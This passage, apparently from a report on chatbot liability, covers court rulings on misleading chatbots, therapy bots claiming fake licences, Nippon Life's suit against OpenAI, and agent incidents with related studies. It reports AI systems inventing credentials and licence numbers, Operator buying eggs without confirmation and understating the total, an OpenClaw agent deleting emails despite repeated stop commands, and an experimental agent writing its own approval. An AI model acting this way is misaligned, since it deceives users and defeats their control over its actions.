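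In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000. Rivers decided this one on written submissions alone, and an employee rather than a lawyer appears to have represented the airline. Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks* notes that the decision applies only to the dispute before the tribunal.

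The tribunal's decision may not be about AI in the current sense. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine, in *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. If so, a person probably wrote or approved the misleading sentence, which would make carelessness easier to infer than with a model that generates each reply afresh. The magazine also raises the question of whether a chatbot's developer owes any duty to customers who have no contract with the developer, which the tribunal did not face.

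### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

A German court has since heard the fuller defence that Air Canada did not make. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. When asked about the doctors' qualifications, the company's chatbot called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had completed specialist training. It then gave them two specialist titles that do not exist, and each time offered an appointment.

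Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it using only accurate text from the company, and that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. But the court treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct, because the company had put the chatbot into operation and had enough influence over it. That influence was evident after the association complained, when an added instruction and a keyword filter stopped the false answers. In the court's view, the company should have foreseen both the question and the risk of an invented answer.

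The judges also rejected the idea that consumers distrust chatbots. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more because machines seem less prone to error, but they cited no evidence for this. Their other argument, that a company expecting distrust would hardly have installed a chatbot, is persuasive. The court left open whether a user who provokes a false answer with leading questions should be treated differently.

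The Hamm ruling is stronger authority than *Moffatt* on whether a chatbot's statements count as the company's own, but it does not deal with compensation. The court granted an injunction under unfair competition law and €260 in costs for the association's warning letter, neither of which required proof that a customer had lost money. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

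Other German courts have applied similar reasoning to companies that offer AI systems to the general public. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court called the summaries Google's "own statements" and rejected the defence that users can check the sources. A Hamburg court held Grok's operator liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In both cases, the injured parties were the subjects of the statements, not customers who had relied on them.

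DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision as of June. It reports signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for chatbots on their own websites. That would go further than *Moffatt*, which formally rests on negligence. A California statute enacted in 2025, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

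The clearest contrast is a Chinese case in which a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. Sixth Tone reported that when the user presented contrary evidence, the chatbot offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if its information was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the court did not regard the chatbot as the provider's agent, representative or messenger. The court found no evidence that the provider had used the software to convey an intention to pay, and held that the user could not reasonably have relied on the offer.

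This result is compatible with *Moffatt*. Air Canada put its chatbot online to answer questions about matters such as fares, and the misleading answer was about a fare. Apparent authority requires that the user's belief be traceable to the provider's conduct, and the Chinese provider had done nothing to suggest that its chatbot could settle claims against it. The Hangzhou court also found that the provider had taken reasonable care, partly because it had used standard methods to improve accuracy and had displayed prominent warnings.

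### What a disclaimer would have changed

Air Canada does not appear to have relied on any disclaimer on its website. It invoked its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers, but never supplied the text, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. The decision therefore does not settle what effect a clear warning would have had.

A notice beside the chat window warning that answers may be wrong would have addressed Rivers's question about why customers should double-check, and it would have weakened Moffatt's case on reliance. The Hangzhou ruling suggests that some courts would give such a notice considerable weight. The Hamm court rejected an argument about what consumers generally know, not one about a warning they had actually seen. Still, its reasoning suggests that a company cannot easily invite customers to ask a chatbot about its services and then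 blame them for believing the answers.

A more specific notice, such as "This assistant cannot approve refunds or change fare rules", would probably protect a company better. A customer who had read it could hardly claim to have believed that the chatbot had that authority. But the notice would not have defeated Moffatt's claim, because the chatbot had neither approved a refund nor changed a rule. It had misdescribed an existing rule, and a support chatbot's job is to describe such rules correctly.

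## Chatbots that present themselves as licensed professionals

Meta's AI Studio lets people build and share chatbot characters, many of them therapists. In spring 2025, a 404 Media reporter found that some of these chatbots on Instagram falsely claimed to be licensed. *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes how the reporter told one about severe depression and asked whether it was licensed. It falsely said it was a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and more than ten years of experience, and gave a made-up licence number, LP94372. It also promised that the conversation was "completely confidential" and offered to help the reporter verify the number with a licensing body. Over several weeks, most of the therapy bots that the reporter pressed for credentials produced similar false ones.

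These characters may claim false credentials that their creators did not write. The Consumer Federation of America, a non-profit, made its own chatbot on Meta's platform and instructed it not to say it was licensed. According to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*, the chatbot still claimed a North Carolina licence and gave a fake number. This is probably because a language model playing a therapist produces the answers a therapist would give, and real therapists have licences.

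The Consumer Federation of America and some twenty other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, and the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states, to investigate Meta and the role-play site Character.AI (*Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies*). One Character.AI character that called itself a licensed therapist had exchanged 46 million messages. The count doesn't measure how many users believed the claim, and some were surely playing along. Meta has since added a scripted reply saying that the chatbot is not licensed. Characters that have nothing to do with therapy also give this reply when someone types "licensed therapist", so it seems to depend on a keyword, and a user who never asks about a licence may never see it.

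### What a client infers from a licence

A person who believes a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist will assume that it has relevant training. *AB 489* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on the subject, points out that training a model is not the same as earning a degree. It also quotes the California Psychological Association, whose members tested a therapist chatbot and found that it did not respond appropriately to suicidal statements.

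The person will also expect confidentiality. According to the federation's complaint, the platforms' terms contradict this expectation by letting the companies use conversations to train AI systems and target advertisements. The committee adds that companies such as Character.AI are not bound by the federal and Californian laws that protect patients' medical information. Users may face the consequences much later. Character.AI's parent company is now in bankruptcy, and its records include private conversations about mental health, some of them with characters that posed as psychologists. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for privacy protections in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

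A licence also implies a duty of care and a regulator who can enforce it. A client mistreated by a psychologist can complain to the board that issued the licence, and the board can revoke it. Nobody issued LP94372, so there is no licence to revoke and no board to hear a complaint. The committee argues that companies design these chatbots to maximise time on the platform rather than to care for users. It gives little evidence of how any particular company trains its models, but users would have no professional regulator to turn to whatever the company's motives.

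A user can hold any of these beliefs while knowing that the chatbot is software. For example, they might suppose that a health authority has tested and approved it. Requiring a system to say it is an AI therefore corrects only part of the mistake.

### Where information ends and advice begins

The law reserves only some talk about health, money or legal rights for professionals. In Illinois, for example, only licensed lawyers may practise law, and the state's Supreme Court has defined practice broadly. Its definition covers preparing court papers, managing cases for clients, drafting legal documents and, in general, "all advice to clients", as quoted in Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's (2026) complaint against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

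Rule 60(b) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure illustrates the difference between legal information and legal advice. The rule lets a judge reopen a closed case on certain grounds, including new evidence and misconduct by the opposing party. A website that lists these grounds gives every reader the same information. Someone who reads a person's papers, tells her that her case meets one of the grounds and drafts the motion has given advice and prepared a court document. She may represent herself without a licence, but her helper may not represent her without one. Kalish (2026) argues in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that an unlicensed friend who gave this help would plainly break the law.

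The restriction exists mainly to protect the client. Kalish cites an 1841 Illinois case, *Robb v. Smith*, in which the court rejected a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The judges thought litigants needed protection from the ignorance of "pretenders". Other states were more relaxed. An 1842 New Hampshire statute let every citizen over 21 practise law.

When a human adviser moves from informing to recommending, the change is usually noticeable. A chatbot can make the same move between one message and the next, for example when a user asks what Rule 60(b) says, then uploads a letter and asks what to do. An instruction only to be helpful gives the model no reason to avoid recommending. *Interaction Readiness* (Venkatesh, 2026) found a similar problem in tutoring. The study scored 50 randomly chosen conversations between university students and a chatbot that had apparently been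 told only to act as a "helpful assistant". The chatbot misjudged what a tutor may do more often than it judged this correctly. In one conversation it wrote a student's personal response to a film. Nothing in the text was obviously false, so a test of accuracy could miss the problem. The sample is small and the model, apparently GPT-4o-mini, is old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current systems fail.

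Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the line between legal information and unauthorised practice depends on what the company has built the system to do, not on whether its answers are accurate or carry a disclaimer.

### California restricts the title, Illinois the service

California already prohibited people from using certain professional titles without a licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489*, signed in October 2025, extends those prohibitions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or "functionality", which should include what a chatbot tells its users. It also prohibits any suggestion that a licensed human is providing the advice. Health licensing boards can seek injunctions, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a popular chatbot character could accumulate thousands.

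This law allows a chatbot to discuss depression as long as it does not pretend to be a psychologist. It covers only health professions, so it does not apply to a chatbot that poses as a lawyer. It also does not specify who "deploys" a character built by a member of the public on Meta's platform, although the company that develops the underlying system would find it hard to avoid the law entirely.

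Illinois went further in 2025 with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Offering therapy through a chatbot breaks this rule even if the chatbot truthfully describes itself as unlicensed software. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. If a therapist uses AI to help with recorded sessions, the client must consent in writing, and accepting general terms of use does not count. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

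The Act exempts self-help materials that do not "purport to offer" therapy. A web page of breathing exercises is clearly exempt. A general-purpose chatbot that calms a user after a panic attack is a harder case. The Act defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, but the company may never have called its product therapy.

By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating AI, although President Trump had warned them not to.

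Chatbots have continued to claim licences they do not hold. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, relying in part on a medical licence number that a chatbot had invented. A month later, a Spotlight PA reporter found that chatbots on five other sites would also claim to be doctors licensed in the state and give false licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The reporter created the doctor character on sites that did not already have one, so the test shows that these sites allow the claim, but not how many users encounter it without looking for it.

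### Nippon Life's suit over legal advice

Nippon Life's complaint arose from a dispute with Graciela Dela Torre, who had sued the insurer over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he explained that the settlement prevented it. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft a motion under Rule 60(b).

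One of the motion's arguments relied on the part of the rule about misconduct by an opposing party, but the alleged misconduct was her own former lawyer's. The mistake was in applying the rule to her case, which is work the law reserves for lawyers. A correct summary of the rule would not have harmed her. In February 2025, the judge refused to reopen the case, finding that "second thoughts" were not a valid reason. Dela Torre then filed dozens of motions and other requests in that case and a second one. At least one filing cited a decision that does not exist.

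Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million. It accuses the company of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and assisting her abuse of the courts. Nothing suggests that she mistook ChatGPT for a lawyer, and in one filing she described it as a tool for people who represent themselves. A law on false titles would therefore not answer a question the suit raises, which is whether a company can practise law through software that never claims to be a lawyer.

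OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argues in its filing that ChatGPT is not a person and does not use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". It calls the product a research aid that improves access to justice, and notes that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI says Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use a tool to do so, and that she was responsible for her own arguments. It has also argued that Illinois law bars the claims, as does litigation privilege, which shields conduct in court proceedings from later suits, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026).

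Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help to litigants while denying that it has any legal ability. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a legal textbook also helps litigants without knowing anything, but a textbook cannot read a lawyer's letter and draft a reply. The point that ChatGPT is not a person also helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because if software cannot practise law, the next question is whether the company that offers it is responsible. Nippon Life argues in its reply that OpenAI is responsible for its tool.

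The insurer's case also has two weaknesses. First, Nippon Life relied on a statute written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the newer 1917 Illinois law against corporations practising law, which Kalish calls the obvious fit. Second, licensing protects clients from bad advice, but Nippon Life was the opponent of the person who received the advice. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

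The complaint also notes that OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Such a term has limited value if the product still gives that advice. Meta and Character.AI had similar terms while hosting popular therapy characters, and the Consumer Federation of America cited the mismatch as evidence of deception.

### Suits over medical advice and safety claims

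Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Because the misrepresentation allegation concerns OpenAI's own description of its product, the states may be able to prove it without showing that ChatGPT practised medicine or claimed a licence.

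In a private suit against OpenAI, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He will have to show that the advice caused the delay, much as a claimant in negligent misrepresentation must show reliance.

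### Users who hand over their decisions

Some users treat an AI system as an authority even when it has claimed no credentials. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. To protect privacy, the researchers used software that rates and summarises conversations in groups. The software looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, and for conditions that make this more likely.

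One of these conditions is "authority projection", in which a user places the AI above themselves. In one group of conversations, users called the chatbot "Master" or "guru", asked permission for everyday decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me". This lasted from six to more than a hundred exchanges, on matters including money, relationships and physical safety.

Severe cases are rare. Severe user vulnerability, the most common of the conditions, appeared in about one in 300 conversations, so severe authority projection must be rarer. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. Because so many people use chatbots, even these rates can mean many conversations.

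These figures do not measure how many people misjudge an AI system's authority. Some of the users who asked a "mistress" to punish them were probably role-playing, and the researchers accept that adults sometimes choose to defer. The researchers also had only the conversations to study, so they seldom knew what people did afterwards.

Another of their findings, closer to Dela Torre's experience, is that in some conversations Claude gave definitive verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told the user what to do about the relationship. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". User ratings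 are therefore a poor guide to whether advice helped someone, and a company that trains its models on them may make the problem worse.

### Help that people could not otherwise afford

Strict rules on professional advice could leave some people with no help, Stanford law professor David Engstrom says in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026). He says licensing protects consumers from bad legal services but can also protect lawyers' earnings, and that many people who face a bank or a landlord in court cannot afford a lawyer. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* reports that people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in US federal appeals courts in 2025. Two studies that Kalish cites detected AI writing in more than 18% of filings by such litigants. These numbers show demand for help, but they don't measure whether chatbots improve anyone's chances of winning.

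The objection is weak against California's law because a chatbot can offer the same coping techniques without falsely claiming to have a licence, and users lose nothing of value when it stops making that claim.

It is much stronger against the Illinois ban. The California committee describes a Dartmouth College trial of 210 people in which those who used Therabot, a purpose-built therapy chatbot, had a 51% reduction in symptoms of depression. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial is a poor test of whether Therabot is as good as a therapist, but a relevant one for people whose alternative is no treatment. The trial is not evidence for a character that a stranger has made on Instagram. The Illinois Act, however, treats the two alike, and a licensed therapist could not offer Therabot to clients even under close supervision. Because self-help materials are exempt, the Act may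 also encourage companies to call a product "wellness" rather than test it as a treatment.

Dela Torre's case gives the objection limited support. She had a lawyer, and his answer was correct, so the chatbot did not fill a gap in her access to advice. Nippon Life also had to pay lawyers to answer the filings that followed. But a rule written with Dela Torre in mind could take away the only help available to a tenant who cannot find a lawyer before an eviction hearing.

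Lawmakers could instead require the protections that users expect from a licence. They might allow a therapy chatbot to operate if its provider had tested it in trials, kept conversations confidential, employed clinicians to supervise it and answered to a board that could hear complaints. The Illinois Act does not allow such a service.

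## Operator and OpenClaw: agents that acted when asked for suggestions

The chatbots that gave Jake Moffatt and Graciela Dela Torre bad information could only produce text, so Moffatt still had to buy the ticket and Dela Torre still had to file the motion. An AI agent with a browser or access to an email account can take such steps itself. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator bought eggs for a journalist who had asked it to find some. A year later, an agent running on the software OpenClaw deleted emails that a researcher had asked it only to review. Both users knew they were dealing with software that was working for them, but they mistakenly expected it only to make recommendations.

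### A search for eggs that ended in a purchase

Operator used a web browser much as a person does. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, it read pages from screenshots, clicked and typed, and handed control back to the user when it got stuck. In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Geoffrey Fowler described a week of testing it.

In one test, Fowler told Operator to go into his Comcast account and look for a cheaper internet plan. It reported a plan, at first misreading a $13 saving as a $13 price, and did not change his subscription. In another test, he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address.

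Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services, and he did not think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

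The eggs cost $13.19, but a tip and four fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the order only after placing it and gave the total as $19.68. The AI Incident Database dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

Fowler had asked for information, or at most a recommendation, but finding the answer involved some of the same steps as buying the eggs. A delivery site may show the full price only at checkout, so an agent comparing delivered prices may have to fill a basket and almost complete a purchase. Fowler's remark about adding eggs had allowed the agent to fill a basket, but not to pay. A card was already on file, so the agent could go from searching to ordering with little more than a click.

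OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask for confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally" failed to ask, which suggests that the egg order was not the only case. The company promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests, but it did not explain this failure. Operator also handed control back to the user when it got stuck, but that did not prevent the purchase because a checkout page with a saved card presents no difficulty.

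Fowler had good reasons to expect a list of prices. He had written "find", the same word had produced only a report on his Comcast account, and OpenAI's own rule excluded an unapproved purchase. (Who bears the cost of such an order depends heavily on what the records show the shopper authorised.)

### An inbox and a lost instruction

According to Fortune (2026), Summer Yue is director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta. She was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home and communicating with it from her phone. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer, change files and send messages.

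The agent was already archiving old mail in some of Yue's other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware. She then asked it to check "this inbox too" and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted emails in bulk.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident and describes her screenshot of the chat, where the agent posted its commands as it ran them. One command, which it labelled the "nuclear option", would trash everything older than 15 February not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the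 keys to her emails*.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she had become overconfident. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which agent software replaces a long conversation with a summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote.

This diagnosis comes from the user, Yue, who did not present it as complete. When someone suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand. She added that she might have missed one and had not yet worked that part out.

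Afterwards the agent apologised and told Yue that it had saved a permanent rule to show a plan and get approval before acting. A rule saved in a file can survive the next compaction, but the model may still fail to follow it.

### How a summary can turn advice into action

A language model works only from the text it receives at each step, and its context window limits how much text that can be. As a long task approaches this limit, the agent software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original conversation and continues from the summary. If the summary describes the task but omits the user's conditions, the agent continues the task without the instruction to wait.

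Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran an experiment based on Yue's case. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent had a working delete command, and the instruction was the only safeguard against its use. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not approve any deletion. The researchers made 20 runs up to the point where the user sent this message, then continued each run separately with five different messages, for 100 sessions in all.

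The agent deleted no emails before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). In the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction, it deleted emails in 28 (37%). These percentages are rough because they depend on only 20 different summaries, but they support Yue's explanation. One summary that dropped the instruction also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so a routine summary changed the agent's role from recommending to acting.

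Losing the instruction is only part of the problem, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the scripted user repeated the instruction right after compaction. In one of these sessions, the agent itself wrote text resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while also running the delete command, and eventually deleted eight emails.

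The experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that was well behind the best models of 2026. But stronger models also lose instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from early 2026 on long programming tasks. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules, and about two were missing by the tenth.

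In records of real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They note that an agent can reread its own files to recover its progress, but a user's restriction may exist only in the conversation. Forcing earlier and more frequent compaction hardly changed the task scores of the models with the largest context windows. An agent can therefore keep doing good work after losing a restriction, so users can't rely on the quality of the results to tell them it was lost.

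Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a fairly simple way to preserve a user's standing instructions. A second, small model picks out the instructions as they arrive, keeps them in a separate list and attaches that list to every summary. In their wider tests, this kept more than 90% of the instructions, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average. For deletions, a confirmation step outside the main model would be safer still, because it would work even if that model ignored the list.

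Yue was probably right about the agent's role when she gave the instruction. If her account is correct, her belief became false during the compaction, through no action of her own. In her posts, she doesn't mention any notice of the change.

### Mode error in a cockpit and in a chat window

Pilots had a similar problem long before AI agents existed. An autopilot can descend at a set angle or a set vertical speed, and the same number on a dial can mean either, depending on the mode. A *mode error* is a mistake a person makes because they believe a system is in a different mode from the one it is in. A well-known suspected case is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in the mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute,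 a far steeper descent.

*Automation surprise* is the broader experience of an automated system doing something its operator did not expect. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) recounts how Nadine Sarter and David Woods documented it in aviation, where cockpit automation took actions that were correct but confused its operators.

A cockpit has a limited set of modes, and pilots are trained to read the display that names the active one. Chat users usually have much less to guide them. They type questions, requests for advice and orders into the same box, and the model has to infer from the wording which kind of help they want. Yue's agent was allowed to archive mail in some accounts but only to make suggestions about another. One sentence in the chat marked this difference, and once it was gone, the conversation may have contained no other sign of it.

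The replies can look alike too. Operator reported a cheaper internet plan and a completed purchase in the same interface, so a user would have had to read the text to know that it had spent money. Yue had no separate stop button on her phone and could only send more messages to the agent that was ignoring them. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon use an OpenClaw inbox deletion as an example of failed intervention in their study of AI incidents, because repeated commands to stop had no effect.

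The aviation terms only partly fit the two incidents. In a typical mode error, a person's own input causes the harm, as the crew's setting may have done near Strasbourg. Fowler and Yue gave instructions that were suitable for an agent in any mode, but they didn't watch the agent closely enough. Fowler walked away from the computer, which is sensible during a price search but risky during a purchase. Mode error can explain why nobody was there to stop the order, but not why Operator placed it.

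The aviation term "automation surprise" fits Yue's case better than Fowler's. Operator broke OpenAI's rule about confirmations, so its purchase was also a malfunction. If Yue's agent was working from a summary with the instruction to clean up the inbox, the deletions were consistent with the instructions it still had. Designers can show users the agent's current role, for example with a planning mode in which the agent cannot act.

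### Twenty students and an email to a professor

Incidents like these show that an agent can act when its user expects advice, but they do not show how people in general react when an agent acts for them. Pochampally and colleagues studied these reactions at Virginia Tech with 20 computer science undergraduates, chosen from 64 students who answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT and 12 had some experience with tools that act for a user, but none had used OpenClaw.

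Each student used OpenClaw for five tasks, always in the same order, on a study computer with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated seven things from 1 to 5. In the table, "transparency" is how well they understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. "Approval" is how much they wanted it to ask first, and "checking" is how much they wanted to verify the result themselves.

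| Task | Success | Trust | Supervision needed | Usefulness | Transparency | Approval | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.10 | 4.35 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
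| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 3.70 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Average trust was 3.10 for the email task, compared with 3.95 for the internship recommendation and 3.85 for the schedule. The wish for prior approval was 4.65 for the email task, compared with 2.50 for the internship recommendation and 2.55 for the schedule. The difference in the wish for approval was statistically significant between the email task and each of the other four tasks. The difference in trust was statistically significant for all of them except the schedule.

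High stakes alone do not explain this result. Submitting the wrong version of an assignment could lose a student marks, yet the submission check scored about the same as the low-stakes tasks. The agent only identified the right file, which the student could look at before doing anything, whereas the email went to someone else and could not be taken back. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, so the study does not establish whether irreversibility, the presence of another person or something else made the difference.

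The researchers call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, regret that an agent did more than the user would have authorised, even though it did the job competently. They distinguish it from automation surprise, in which people do not understand what the system did or why. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One thought that sending without a check was risky but that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

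The idea is useful, but the email task is not a good test of it, because the instructions told students to have the agent draft *and send* the message. The agent did what they asked. One student acknowledged having told it to send the email and still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". That student understood the agent's role but wanted a final look at the email, which is a preference about how an agent should act. Fowler, by contrast, had never asked for a purchase.

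Another possible, simpler explanation for the ratings is that some students trusted the agent less because they thought the email could have been better. Delegation regret is supposed to be separate from disappointment with the result, but the email task had the lowest success score of the five, at 3.70.

The transparency rating is the closest thing in the study to a measure of role misattribution. If students had misunderstood what the agent was about to do, they should have rated the email task lower on transparency. The email task did get the lowest rating, 3.20, but the differences between tasks were not statistically significant. With 20 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this is weak evidence either way.

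The schedule task offers better evidence of mistaken expectations. Eight of the 20 students had expected only an answer and were surprised that OpenClaw had also saved a schedule file in their folder. One student wrote that "OpenClaw created an additional file" and "failed to mention" it. This was a small mistake about the agent's role. It did not make the group as a whole want much more control, since the approval score for the schedule was among the lowest.

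The study has other limits. The tasks came in a fixed order, so the email, which was second, may have been the first time students saw the agent do something with consequences. The researchers also tested only one agent, in a version that sent messages without a preview. They argue that people with less technical knowledge would be at least as cautious as computer science students. Such people might plausibly want to approve an email at least as much, but they might also be less likely to notice an unexpected file.

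### Consulting, drafting and acting

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group of 121 people in the United States and Britain how much they would let an AI system do. They introduced participants to three AI advisors through eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for work. The advisors differed in whether their recommendations, their reasons or both matched the participant's values, which the researchers had measured with a questionnaire.

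Participants then considered six new situations. Three involved personal messages, such as an apology, and three affected other people, such as screening job candidates. For each situation, they chose which advisor they would consult and which they would let act on their behalf, and could answer "None of them" to either question. They also said whether they would let an advisor draft replies to five friends, knowing they could edit the drafts.

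Participants turned down all three advisors in 12% of the choices about consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about acting. The consulting and acting figures are directly comparable because they concern the same six situations. The drafting figure comes from different situations, so it is weaker evidence that reluctance rose steadily. It made little difference whom the task affected, as participants refused to let any advisor act in 37% of the choices about personal messages and 40% of the choices that affected others.

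The 26-point gap between consulting and acting means that in at least a quarter of cases, a participant would have taken an AI system's advice but not let any of the advisors act. A system that moved from advising to acting without telling these people would be doing something they had refused. In 62% of cases, though, participants were willing to let an advisor act without having seen how it would handle the situation. All the choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful when a real message is about to go out.

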